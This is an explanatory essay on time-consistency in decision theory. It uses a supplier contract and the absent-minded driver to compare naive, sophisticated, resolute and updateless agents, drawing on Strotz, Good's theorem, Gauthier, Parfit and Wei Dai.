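# Time-consistency and ex post regret for learned agents that update their beliefs

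## How learning can turn an agent against its own plan

An agent is time-consistent if it later carries out the policy it planned without anything forcing it to. Economists have studied failures of time-consistency since the 1950s, mostly in people who mean to save and then spend. Philosophers use time-consistency to test theories of rational choice. It matters for any agent that makes a promise and then goes on learning, because the agent may adopt a policy that looks best and then find out something that makes keeping it look disadvantageous. What the agent should do then depends a good deal on why its later judgement differs from its plan. Under some fairly ordinary conditions, the plan and the later judgement can't differ.

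### A supply contract

Suppose a supplier can sign a contract to deliver a machine part for a price of 100. The part will cost 40 to make with probability 0.8 and 150 with probability 0.2, and the supplier learns which after signing but before shipping. The buyer values delivery at 120 and signs only if it expects delivery at either cost. If the supplier fails to ship, neither side pays the other and no court enforces the contract.

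A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does after every possible history of observations. The supplier will make one observation with two possible results, so once the buyer has signed there are four policies: deliver in both cases, deliver only at 40, deliver only at 150, or never deliver. The supplier's prior is its probabilities before an observation, here 0.8 and 0.2, and its posterior is its probabilities afterwards. The standard rule for updating is conditionalisation: once an agent becomes certain of some proposition, its new probabilities equal its old ones conditional on that proposition (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*).

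An agent can judge a policy at three stages. Ex ante, before any observation, always delivering is worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 50 = 38, and having no contract is worth 0. Ex post, once the outcome is known, delivery has either earned 60 or lost 50. Interim judgements come after some observations but not all. Suppose a market report comes out after the signing. It warns of a shortage nine times in ten when the cost will be 150 and one time in ten when it will be 40. A warning then has probability 0.26 and raises the probability of the high cost from 0.2 to about 0.69, so always delivering is now worth about −16. Without a warning, the same policy would be worth about 57.

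The weighted average of those interim values, with weights 0.26 and 0.74, is exactly 38 by the law of total expectation. The main result below uses the same law.

Each policy's ex ante value depends on the buyer. The table compares the buyer in the example with an easygoing one who signs regardless of what the supplier intends.

| Policy | Buyer who signs regardless | Buyer who signs only if it expects delivery in both cases |
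|---|---|---|
| Deliver in both cases | 38 | 38 |
| Deliver only at 40 | 48 | 0 |
| Deliver only at 150 | −10 | 0 |
| Never deliver | 0 | 0 |

With the demanding buyer, the supplier's best policy is to deliver in both cases. One time in five, the part costs the supplier 150 but sells for 100, and the supplier can choose not to ship it.

### Naive, sophisticated and precommitted agents

The usual classification of agents in this position goes back to a problem that involves no learning. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over a period and whose expectations about future wants and means all come true. The consumer weighs each future pleasure by its distance from the present, so the weights change just because time passes.

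A consumer might give this year a weight of 1, next year 0.5 and the year after 0.4. In 1956, this consumer counts 1958 four-fifths as much as 1957. When 1957 arrives, the consumer counts 1958 only half as much as 1957, and wants to spend more that year than the 1956 plan allowed. Strotz showed that consumers of this kind will in general keep to their plans only if the discount function has the form k^t, a constant rate of discount, because the relative weight of any two dates then stays the same as they approach. He called this the harmony case.

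A consumer who doesn't notice that their later selves won't follow their plans keeps making plans and breaking them. Economists now call such an agent naive. In Strotz's account, a consumer who does notice has two strategies. One is precommitment, which means closing off later options or arranging a penalty for breaking the plan. The other is what Strotz called consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those the consumer will actually follow. Later writers call an agent that plans in this second way sophisticated.

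Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, model the three types mathematically for an agent that must decide when to quit, such as a gambler in a casino. The naive gambler solves the whole problem again at every point and takes only the first step of each solution. The precommitted gambler solves it once, at the start, and follows that solution throughout, so the two begin with the same plan and differ only in whether they carry it out. The sophisticated gambler works backwards from the last period, making each choice with the later ones taken as given. Hu and Zhou also give a procedure that turns a naive gambler into a sophisticated one. The naive gambler looks at what it actually did, plans on the assumption that it will do so again, and repeats. Over T periods this takes at most T − 1 rounds. The resulting gambler predicts its later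 choices correctly, but it still can't hold itself to the plan it would have liked best.

In the supply contract, a naive supplier signs intending to deliver in both cases, then backs out if the cost proves to be 150. If the buyer believes the plan, the supplier averages 48 and the buyer goes without its part one time in five. A buyer who expects the supplier to back out won't sign. A sophisticated supplier knows that it would refuse to ship at 150 and that the buyer knows this too, so it gets no contract and earns 0. A precommitted supplier averages 38. It might, for instance, leave a bond of 60 with a third party, who gives it to the buyer if the part doesn't arrive. At a cost of 150, shipping loses 50 and not shipping loses 60, so the supplier ships.

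The standard example comes from the *Odyssey*, which is also the source of Strotz's epigraph. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and still get home. He expects their song to change his mind, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "resolute" approach alongside the naive and sophisticated ones. A resolute agent, in suitable circumstances, sticks to the strategy that first looked best, even with nothing forcing it to. The encyclopedia doubts that this makes sense if the agent really is free to act on its preferences at a later choice point.

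Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often. His explanation was that they face risk and uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities. People will give something up to commit themselves, but they will also do so to keep their options open. His model left uncertainty out, but it is most of the difficulty for an agent that learns, because the bond that makes the supplier ship at 150 also makes it ship after a discovery that neither party considered when they signed.

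### Why learning alone does not break a plan

Shefrin (2025) distinguishes two behaviours that economists call dynamic inconsistency. In the first, people put things off as time passes. In the second, they make contingency plans about risks, then change their minds as the contingencies play out. Strotz's consumer shows the first behaviour, and the supplier shows something closer to the second. It would be wrong, or at least premature, to blame the new information for the supplier's behaviour.

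Suppose an agent maximises expected utility, has a correct prior, updates by conditionalisation and forgets nothing, and suppose its environment reacts only to what it does. Then the policy that is best ex ante is still best at every history the agent reaches with positive probability, so even very bad news gives it no reason to depart from its plan.

The proof is short. Write V(π) for the expected utility of a policy π at the outset. Let h be a history that π reaches with probability p, where p is greater than zero, and write V(π | h) for the expected utility of π given that h has happened. By the law of total expectation,

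V(π) = p · V(π | h) + (1 − p) · V(π | not h).

Suppose that π is the best policy ex ante but that at h some other continuation would be better by an amount d. Let π′ be the policy that copies π everywhere except from h onwards, where it switches to the better continuation. The two policies prescribe the same acts on the way to h, and the environment reacts only to acts, so π′ also reaches h with probability p. The policies also behave alike in every history that misses h, so the last term of the equation doesn't change. Therefore V(π′) = V(π) + p · d, which is more than V(π). This contradicts the assumption that π is the best policy, so there is no better continuation at h.

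The argument requires p to be positive. If the policy never leads to h, then p · d is zero however large d is, so the policy can be optimal ex ante and still prescribe a bad action at h.

With the easygoing buyer, the supplier meets every condition. Its best policy, worth 48, is to deliver only if the cost is 40. If the cost turns out to be 150, the supplier follows that policy by not shipping. This isn't a change of mind, because a good policy already specifies what to do after bad news.

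According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hammond argued in the 1970s and 1980s that only a fully Bayesian agent can plan to pursue whichever path through a decision tree looks best at the start. Skyrms showed in 1993 that a sophisticated expected-utility maximiser who plans to learn by some rule other than conditionalisation will make choices that add up to a sure loss in specially contrived sequences. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximiser who conditionalises will always look at free evidence before deciding. These results are reassuring about learning as long as their conditions hold.

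### Four ways the result fails

**Others respond to the policy itself.** The proof fails for this reason in the demanding buyer example. The supplier starts with a policy of always delivering, then changes it to not ship at the history "contract signed, cost 150". The proof counts this as a gain of 0.2 × 50 = 10. But the buyer responds to what the supplier would do, so it now declines to sign. The probability of reaching that history drops from 0.2 to 0, and the supplier also loses the profitable history, which was worth 0.8 × 60 = 48. The net change is 10 − 48 = −38. The proof wrongly assumes that π′ reaches h as often as π does.

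Good's theorem fails here too. If the supplier had to ship before learning its cost, it would do so, because delivery has an expected value of 38 under its prior. The buyer would expect this and sign. If the supplier can learn its cost early and nothing binds it to ship, there is no contract, so the free evidence leaves it 38 worse off. Philosophers discuss a starker version called counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor rewards an agent on one result of a coin toss for what it would have paid on the other.

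An agent can turn against its own plan without learning anything about the world. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz studies causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about. He first proves a result similar to the one above: if a plan maximises expected utility on the assumption that the agent will follow it, then the rest of the plan also does so once the agent has carried out the beginning, provided no relevant information arrives in between. He then gives a case where a plan breaks down anyway.

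An agent chooses whether to press a first button and then whether to press a second, and a predictor who has foreseen both choices with certainty has set the payoffs in advance. If the predictor foresaw the agent pressing only the first button, pressing neither pays $15 and anything else pays $12. If the predictor foresaw anything else, pressing both pays $10 and all other choices pay nothing. At the start, the only stable plan is to press both. An agent that expected to press only the first would believe that pressing neither paid $15, and would want to switch. But once it has pressed the first button, it can no longer get the $15, so stopping there becomes a stable choice, and the $12 for stopping beats the $10 for pressing the second. Under the version of causal decision theory that picks the best stable choice, the agent now abandons its plan, even though nothing has happened except its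 own first move.

**The prior was wrong, or left something out.** The proof assumes that the posterior comes from the prior by conditionalisation, not that the prior is accurate. An agent with badly mistaken probabilities can therefore carry out its plan without internal conflict, and only a better-informed observer would object. Conflict begins when the agent itself rejects the prior. If the chance of the high cost is q, always delivering is worth 60 − 110q, which is negative once q passes 6/11, or about 0.55. A supplier that decides it should have set q at 0.6 from the start will conclude that its policy was always worth −6 and that the promise was a miscalculation.

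Omissions from the prior are harder to handle. Suppose an export ban, which the supplier had never considered, raises the cost to 400. The supplier had assigned the ban no probability, so it cannot conditionalise on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this unawareness and describes one proposal for repairing the prior, the Reverse Bayesianism of the economists Karni and Vierø. Under this rule, when an agent becomes aware of something new, the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same. The supplier would keep its four-to-one odds between 40 and 150 but lower both probabilities to make room for the ban. If the ban had a probability of 0.1, a promise to deliver at any cost would have been worth 4.2; at 0.15, it would have been worth −12.7. Several philosophers reject the rule, and it doesn't specify how much probability to give the new possibility,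 which in this case determines whether the promise was a good one. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) uses truncated decision trees, in which the agent has to put a subjective value on the branches it has not modelled. This is probably closer to the situation of real agents than having a complete prior.

**The objective changes when the agent updates.** The proof adds up expected utilities history by history, but some objectives, such as those that penalize variance, can't be added up that way. For an investor who wants a high average return and a low variance, the variance has two parts: the uncertainty that will remain within each history, and the spread between the averages of different histories. The second part vanishes once the investor knows which history is the real one. The policy of always delivering has a variance of 1,936 (a standard deviation of 44), all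 of it from the spread between the two costs. A supplier that disliked variance would therefore care a great deal about it before learning the cost and not at all afterwards.

Probability distortion has a similar effect. Cumulative prospect theory models how people actually weigh gambles, including the distorted weights they give to probabilities. Hu and Zhou describe how this distortion can lead a gambler who plans to keep playing while winning and stop when losing to do the opposite at the table. Strotz's discounting is another example. In *Equilibrium Policy on Dividend and Capital Injection under Time-inconsistent Preferences*, Hu and Zhou (2025) study shareholders who decide when an insurance company should pay dividends. With a constant discount rate, standard dynamic programming solves the problem. With other discount functions it generally fails, because the remainder of an optimal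 policy may no longer be optimal, as Bellman's principle requires. A sophisticated shareholder then has to treat each later self as another player in a game and look for a policy that no self would depart from alone.

**The agent forgets.** In a standard puzzle, a driver passes two identical exits and can't remember, at either one, whether there has already been an exit. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The driver has to do the same thing at both exits, so the best policy without randomizing is to drive on, for 1. Yet on arriving at an exit, the driver may wrongly conclude that leaving is worth 2 on average, because the exit is equally likely to be either one. A driver who acts on this reasoning leaves at the first exit and gets 0. The proof assumed that an agent can change what it does at h and nowhere else, which a forgetful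 agent can't always do.

Real cases mix these causes. A supplier facing a cost of 150 may have had a reason to make its promise, because the buyer relied on its policy, but may also have come to distrust its prior and so suspect that it priced the promise badly.

### Time-consistent and self-endorsing

Some disputes about these cases are about what words mean. The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* defines its subject as a failure to act according to plan. For example, someone resolves on Tuesday that if they buy whisky on sale the next day, they won't drink it before the weekend, but on Wednesday they buy it and drink it. By that definition, the sophisticated supplier is not dynamically inconsistent, because it plans to do without the contract and then does so.

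Other writers use "dynamic consistency" or "dynamic stability" for the stricter requirement that an agent have no use for commitments. The sophisticated supplier fails this requirement. It would accept a free and unbreakable way to bind itself before meeting the buyer, because the contract is worth 38, and it would even pay nearly that much to be bound. If it could rewrite how it makes decisions, it would become a supplier that ships at 150.

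Time-consistency differs from self-endorsement. An agent is time-consistent if it later carries out the policy it planned, without being forced to. It is self-endorsing if it would not choose to bind or rewrite its later self, even if it could do so without giving anything up. Philosophers call a related property of decision theories self-recommendation. A decision theory recommends itself if an agent using it to choose among decision theories would find it permissible.

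One word came to serve for both properties because they go together where the no-conflict result holds. A supplier with the easygoing buyer keeps to its plan of delivering only at 40, and it would gain nothing by binding itself to that plan. The properties separate when others respond to the policy, and also for Strotz's consumer, who can plan consistently and break no plans but would still precommit if given the chance. The bond doesn't give the supplier either property. A supplier that ships at 150 only to save its deposit is not time-consistent, since the deposit forces it. If it ships at 150 unforced, because that was the best policy at the start, it is time-consistent and before signing has no wish to be otherwise, even though one time in five it loses 50 knowing it could have walked away.

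Whether an agent would rather be bound depends on when it is asked. Before signing, the supplier gains 38 by being bound. Once it knows that the cost is 150, it would pay up to 50 to be free. Strotz expected anyone who precommits to regret it later, and remarked that precommitting would otherwise have been pointless. How much this regret should count against the commitment depends on the benchmark used to measure it.

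The ability to bind oneself is not always an advantage. In another of Schwarz's cases, an agent does better by making its choices one at a time than by choosing a whole plan, because a predictor who foresees the choice of a plan leaves the agent with worse options.

Breaking one's own plans is hard to defend, since the naive supplier was wrong about what it would do. Whether a lack of self-endorsement is a flaw is more contentious. Someone who defends the sophisticated supplier can grant that a different kind of supplier would have earned 38, and still hold that once the buyer has signed, shipping at a cost of 150 loses 50 and gains nothing. Defining stability as not needing commitments, and then faulting the supplier for being unstable, assumes the point at issue. The critic has to show that the missing 38 is the supplier's own fault, and not just a consequence of dealing with a buyer who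 could predict what it would do.

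## The view that an agent should act on its current beliefs

Sophisticated choice began as a description of people who know their own weaknesses. It is also the view that a rational agent should always do what is best given its current beliefs, and should plan knowing that it will do the same in the future.

The case for acting on current beliefs is strong. By the time the supplier learns that the part will cost 150, the buyer has already signed, and neither shipping nor refusing can change that. The supplier's choice now affects only whether it loses 50. Its posterior includes everything that went into its prior, plus the cost, so going back to the prior would discard the fact that matters most to the decision.

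A defender also denies that the supplier is passing up a better plan. Always delivering is worth 38 only to a supplier that will do it, and this one won't. Schwarz draws a useful distinction, though he defines it for cases in which no news arrives between choices. A plan is rationally choosable if it would be the right pick for an agent that could settle everything at once. It is rationally implementable if, at each choice point, the agent could rationally do what the plan prescribes. "Always deliver" is choosable but not implementable, and the 38 was never available to a supplier with no means of holding itself to that plan.

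Lesmana and Pun (2021) add a practical reason in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, which develops a way to train software agents to plan like this. Over a long period, events drift away from what the agent expected at the start, and a plan fixed then may suit the new circumstances badly. Lesmana and Pun think we would want a learning agent that acts for a person to keep its plan open to review, which means updating its beliefs and acting on them. This supports the view less than it may seem to, because a full policy already specifies what to do after every observation that the agent foresaw. Drift does damage when it takes the agent into a situation it never considered. Lesmana and Pun also note that their consistent plans are robust only against the agent's own foreseeable changes of preference, and not against risks in the environment.

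### Backward induction on the supply contract

Backward induction is the name for the way a sophisticated agent plans, working from the last decision to the first.

The supplier decides last, and it ships at 40 and defaults at 150. The buyer, who moves just before, anticipates this and declines to sign. Before that, the supplier considers whether to promise delivery. Because the promise doesn't change the later payoffs, it doesn't change the later choices either. The buyer has no reason to believe it and still declines, so the supplier earns 0.

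Before meeting the buyer, the supplier would therefore pay up to 38, the value of the contract, for a device that binds it. A device that cost 10 would leave the supplier with 28.

### When free information helps

The same supplier would also pay not to learn its costs if not knowing them would lead it to ship. This is awkward for the view that agents should use all they know, because one of the best arguments for doing so is Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility.

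Suppose an agent can choose an act a now, or first observe which of several results E₁, E₂, … occurs and then choose. Write P(Eₖ) for the probability of a result and EU(a | Eₖ) for the expected utility of an act given that result. If the agent chooses now, it gets

maxₐ Σₖ P(Eₖ) · EU(a | Eₖ),

because it must pick one act for all the results together. If it looks first, it can pick a different act for each result, and it expects

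Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxₐ EU(a | Eₖ).

The expected value of looking before acting can't be smaller than that of acting without looking, because an agent that looks can still pick the same act whatever the result. It gains in expectation if some result would make it switch.

The theorem holds for the easygoing buyer, who signs regardless. If the supplier had to decide before it knew anything more, it would ship, for an expected payoff of 38. If it could read the market report first, it would ship when there was no warning (probability 0.74), for an expected payoff of about 57, and hold back after a warning (probability 0.26), when shipping would be worth about −16. Its overall average would be 42.2, so the report is worth 4.2. Learning the cost itself would raise the average to 48.

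The proof assumes that the observation is free, that its possible results are mutually exclusive, and that the agent is certain it will conditionalise on the result and then maximise expected utility. It also assumes that making the observation doesn't change how likely the relevant states are or what an act would yield in each of them.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes cases in which gathering information changes more than the agent's beliefs about what it observes. Someone who prefers a crime novel to a biography for the suspense should not read a plot summary before choosing, because the summary would spoil the suspense. In another case, a predictor put $1 in a black box if it foresaw that the agent would look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if it foresaw that the agent would not. The agent thinks these predictions equally likely. Without looking, it takes the white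 box and expects $1. If it looks, then whatever it sees, it infers that the predictor foresaw this and takes the black box, which before looking it values at only 50 cents. A causal decision theorist will therefore refuse to look.

The supply contract fails the same condition, even without an exotic predictor, because the buyer responds to what the supplier will know. A defender can fairly say that Good's theorem was never meant to cover cases like this.

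The theorem also does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a supplier that can only put the chance of a high cost somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4. *Can free evidence be bad?*, by Bradley and Steele, shows this under the plausible existing rules for how such agents should choose. Few real agents have exact probabilities for everything, so this may be the more important exception in practice.

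### Penalties, deposits and reputation

Anyone who wants the supplier to ship at a cost of 150 can make shipping its best choice. A penalty of more than 50 does this if someone can collect it. With no court to enforce the contract, a deposit such as the bond of 60 is safer, because the supplier has already paid it. That bond makes the supplier ship at any cost up to 160. If an export ban pushed the cost to 400, the supplier would forfeit the deposit and keep the part, so the size of the deposit also determines the cost above which the supplier will break its commitment.

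Reputation can deter default without a third party holding money. Suppose the supplier meets a new buyer every year, each buyer hears of any past default, and none will sign with a supplier that has defaulted. If the supplier values each year's earnings at a fraction d of the previous year's, its reputation is worth 38d/(1 − d). When d is above about 0.57, this exceeds the 50 it would save by defaulting. But if everyone knows which buyer will be the last, that buyer won't sign, because the supplier would lose no future earnings by defaulting. The supplier then has no future earnings to protect in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. So reputation works for suppliers that expect to stay in business indefinitely, or at least don't know when they will stop.

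Defenders of sophisticated choice think devices such as the deposit are enough. Once the deposit is in place, the supplier ships at 150 because shipping is then best on its current beliefs, and nobody needs a new theory of rationality to explain why it should. Lesmana and Pun recommend consistent planning when such devices are unavailable or not useful.

An agent that buys commitment devices one at a time can decline those that would hurt it. In one of Schwarz's cases, an agent that chooses step by step gets $125, while one that chooses a whole plan at the start gets $75 on average. An agent that always held itself to its best initial plan could not avoid that loss.

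### The absent-minded driver

The advice to act on current beliefs is clear only if the agent can tell what it should now believe and what it is now deciding, and the absent-minded driver can tell neither. The payoffs, as before, are 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving past both. Nobody else responds to the driver's policy.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, introduced the puzzle and also considered drivers who can randomise. At each exit, such a driver continues with probability p, using a fresh random draw every time. When the driver plans the trip, the value of p is

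4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Then an exit comes into view. A driver who follows the plan sees the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so over many trips three-fifths of the exits they see are first exits. Suppose the driver therefore puts 3/5 on being at the first exit, and reconsiders p for this exit and any later one. From the second exit, continuing gives 1 and leaving gives 4, so the value of p is now

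3/5 · (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 · (4 − 3p).

This is highest at p = 1/3, so the driver wants to abandon the plan. Using p = 1/3 at both exits would lower the average to 1. A sophisticated driver would anticipate this revision and look for a p that they would not want to change on reaching an exit. If the driver's belief has to fit the strategy, the probability of being at the first exit is 1/(1 + p), and only p = 4/9 is optimal given the belief it implies. That strategy averages about 1.19, which is still worse than the original plan.

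Piccione and Rubinstein stress how odd this is. The driver's tastes haven't changed, and the driver was certain all along to reach an exit.

Most replies to Piccione and Rubinstein dispute what the driver controls. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry hold that considerations at the planning and action stages differ but that there is no inconsistency. They argue that the driver at an exit can decide only what to do there and must take behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose the driver continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing now is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had proved that every optimal strategy passes this test. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) connects the test to causal decision theory, since a deviation at one exit doesn't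 cause a deviation at the other, and reports that every game with imperfect recall has an equilibrium of this kind.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) answer their critics. They ask why a driver should think that a change of mind now is no evidence about what the driver will do later in identical circumstances. They are also unconvinced by Gilboa, who replaces the driver with two agents and lets chance decide which of them meets the first exit. That game has an equilibrium in which both agents continue with probability 2/3, but it also has one in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. The Gilboa game's second equilibrium gives an average payoff of 2, which no single forgetful driver can achieve.

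Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, claim that ordinary Bayesian updating solves the problem and that their solution is time-consistent. They divide the trip into two periods. In the second period, a driver who left at the first exit is already on the wrong road, so the sight of an exit rules that possibility out. The driver has therefore learned something after all. Like Piccione and Rubinstein, they put the probability of being at the first exit at 1/(1 + p), but their driver lets this probability vary while comparing different values of p. The expected payoff at an exit is then

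(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p),

which is highest at √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53.

| How the driver chooses | Chance of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the original plan, or controls only the present exit (Aumann and colleagues) | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Resets both exits, with a belief of 3/5 taken from the old plan | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| Resets both exits, with a belief that fits the strategy | 4/9 | 1.19 |
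| Lets the belief vary with the choice (Milano and Perea) | 0.53 | 1.28 |

A driver has no obvious reason to maximise Milano and Perea's formula. Its numerator is twice the value of the plan at the outset, and its denominator, 1 + p, is the average number of exits the driver sees. So their driver is in effect maximising the payoff per exit seen, although the payoff comes once per trip.

Milano and Perea also give a betting argument. A bookmaker offers the driver one bet before the trip on whether they will end up somewhere safe, meaning home or the motel, and another at every exit they see. Milano and Perea prove that the driver can avoid a guaranteed loss only if seeing an exit doubles their odds of safety. The proof is correct, but it constrains only the driver's beliefs, not how they drive. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 starts with odds of two to one and meets the condition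 by moving to four to one, so only the formula favours 0.53.

The best ex ante plan for Milano and Perea's driver is still 2/3, but the driver then does something else. Milano and Perea call this time-consistent because the change comes from new evidence, even though the driver doesn't carry out the plan. They accept that the driver can't rationally commit to either number, because the driver would regret a commitment to 2/3 on reaching an exit, and a commitment to 0.53 looks wrong at the start. If the driver had to choose a strategy in advance and couldn't change it, they would recommend 2/3.

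Piccione and Rubinstein devised something close to a test of whether the driver is self-endorsing. At each exit, a program computes the rational strategy, and the driver can then replace the program with one that continues with some fixed probability. If the computed strategy is to continue with probability 2/3, the driver at the exit would accept some replacements. The driver would never have a reason to replace the program there only if it computed 4/9, but a driver asked before the trip would replace that program at once. The economists think that one should obviously follow the original plan, but they are unsure how to resolve the paradox.

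Aumann and colleagues offer the most natural solution for someone who thinks that agents should act on their current beliefs. They evaluate an act only by what that act causes, which lets the driver keep to the plan. This solution doesn't help the supplier, because the supplier knows exactly where it is and what shipping will cost.

### Whether the loss is the agent's own fault

The main objection to sophisticated choice is that the agent is not self-endorsing, because it foresees its loss and knows that its own way of choosing will cause it. The supplier has no false beliefs before it meets the buyer. Yet a supplier with the same costs and beliefs that simply ships at 150 does better and needs no deposit.

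Milano and Perea observe that commitment is redundant for a rational agent who plans to conditionalise and expects to forget nothing. An agent might still bind itself if it expected to become irrational, as Ulysses did. But commitment is redundant for a rational agent only if nobody else is trying to predict it. The supplier conditionalises, forgets nothing and expects to stay rational by its own standards, yet it would still pay to bind its later self.

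Defenders answer that the supplier is reasoning well in a bad situation. Schwarz's description of Newcomb's problem illustrates this. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it foresees that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. An open box holds $1,000. Agents that take both boxes end up poorer, but because their closed box was empty, they could get only $0 or $1,000, and they took the $1,000. Agents that take one box could get either $1 million or $1,001,000. Similarly, the buyer never offered the sophisticated supplier a contract, so the supplier can't have mishandled it.

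The reply that the situation punishes rational agents is harder to defend for the supplier than for the agent in Newcomb's problem. Newcomb's predictor might be handing out arbitrary prizes for being a certain kind of agent. The buyer wants its part, and it would sign with any supplier that was going to ship at either cost, however that supplier made its decision. It is odd to describe the buyer's refusal to deal with suppliers that won't deliver as a punishment for rationality.

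A defender can separate what it is rational to become from what it is rational to do. Before the signing, current beliefs recommend becoming a supplier that ships at 150, because doing so has good consequences. It doesn't follow that shipping at 150 is right. Similarly, someone offered a fortune to take a pill that makes them believe the earth is flat has good reason to take it, but the belief would still be false. The critic will say that acts are unlike beliefs, because the only standard anyone has proposed for acts is how well the agent does by them, and the supplier that ships does better. But that depends on whether one counts from before the signing or from after the cost is known, and neither side can settle where to start counting by pointing to the 38.

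The dispute matters less where deposits are cheap. If a deposit costs 1 to arrange, the sophisticated supplier earns 37, and few people would reject a theory of rationality over so small a loss. But an agent can buy a commitment device only for a bargain it expects. In counterfactual mugging, the agent first hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed against it, so it had no chance to leave a deposit. A sophisticated agent then keeps its money, while an updateless agent pays because it chooses each action as part of the policy that was best by its prior.

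## The view that an agent should keep the policy that was best at the outset

A resolute agent fits its current actions to the plan it already adopted. A supplier that ships at a cost of 150 with no deposit at risk is an example. McClennen defended resolute choice in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

McClennen wanted the plan to be defensible both when the agent makes it and when the agent has to carry it out. He argues partly that a resolute supplier saves the money a sophisticated one would have to spend on a bond. But at 150 the resolute supplier still loses 50 that it could avoid by breaking its word, and having saved the price of a bond gives it no reason to accept that loss.

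### Reasons drawn from the whole plan

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues that someone who backs out of such a plan has misunderstood their own reasons. His example, adapted from Hume, has two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each does better if they harvest both crops together than if each works alone. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, does not care about the neighbour, and would gain nothing by returning the neighbour's help. The neighbour knows this and does not help, so both harvest alone.

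Gauthier supposes that the farmer wants their life to go as well as possible. The farmer lies badly and the neighbour judges sincerity well, so the farmer can get help only by sincerely assuring the neighbour of help in return. Nobody can sincerely give an assurance that they expect to break, and a rational farmer will expect to break this one if they will have better reason to stay at home. So the farmer must accept that they will have better reason to help. Gauthier proposes that they will, because helping is part of the best overall course of action the farmer can choose. Giving the assurance and then staying at home would be better still, but although the farmer could end up doing both, they could not choose both at the start, because the assurance would then be insincere.

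A defender of sophisticated choice will say that harvesting alone is the best a rational farmer can do. Gauthier replies that rationality, unlike weakness or clumsiness, doesn't limit what a person can do. A rational person chooses among possible acts according to their reasons, and returning the help is possible. An objector might say that reasons change weight over time, so that the whole plan counts most when the farmer gives the assurance and the immediate burden of helping counts most a week later. Gauthier answers that the farmer would foresee that change and so couldn't give the assurance sincerely.

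This argument has a gap. To be sincere, the farmer has to believe that there will be good reason to help, but a false belief would be as useful as a true one. Gauthier nearly grants this when he adds "or at least suppose myself to have" to his claim that the farmer must have such a reason. Someone who thinks agents should act on their current beliefs can therefore agree that holding Gauthier's view of reasons is beneficial and still deny that the view is correct.

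Gauthier thinks an agent can reasonably change its mind about keeping an assurance if the situation was never as the agent took it to be, if the situation has become significantly different from what the agent could reasonably anticipate, or if the agent's values have changed. An export ban might release the supplier on these grounds, but a cost of 150 wouldn't, because the supplier gave it a probability of 0.2 before signing.

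Risk is the harder problem for Gauthier. A farmer who returns the help still ends up better off than one who harvested alone, but a supplier that ships at 150 ends up worse off than one that never signed. Gauthier met the same difficulty in deterrent threats, which are also gambles. The threatener loses nothing if the threat works, but if it fails, the threatener must either back down or carry it out at a loss.

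Parfit (2001) illustrates the difficulty with a man whose enemy keeps threatening to explode a bomb. The man frees himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, which works because the enemy can usually see what he is like. Then, in a momentary lapse, the enemy threatens to blow them both up unless the man hands over a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that it was reasonable to acquire, the man should refuse, even though he will die. According to Parfit, Gauthier once accepted this, but later adopted the principle that it is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better.

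The revised principle spares the man with the coconut and still requires the farmer to help. It doesn't require the supplier to ship at 150, because by then the supplier knows that its reliability has cost it 50 on this contract. A buyer who understood this wouldn't sign, so the supplier can keep the 38 only by following the principle that Gauthier gave up.

### Choosing without updating

Updateless decision theory accepts and generalizes that stronger principle. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post by Wei Dai (2009) on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an agent as a program that receives all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The agent considers every world it thought possible at the outset, without first using the input to narrow down which world it is in. It works out how each world would go if the program returned a given output for that input, and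 picks the output with the best results overall.

Dai later revised the theory, and people now call the original UDT 1.0 and the revision UDT 1.1. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, state both as formulas. Write π* for the agent's own policy, o for what it has observed, u for utility and E for expectation under the prior. UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time:

π*(o) = argmax over actions a of E(u | π*(o) = a).

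UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once, and the agent then does whatever that policy prescribes for o:

π* = argmax over policies π of E(u | π* = π).

The expression "π*(o) = a" corresponds to the agent's thought "in this situation I do a". LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that UDT 1.0 is evidential decision theory without conditioning on the observation o. An evidential agent judges an act by how well things go given that it has observed o and performs the act, whereas a UDT 1.0 agent judges it by how well things go given that it is an agent that responds to o with that act.

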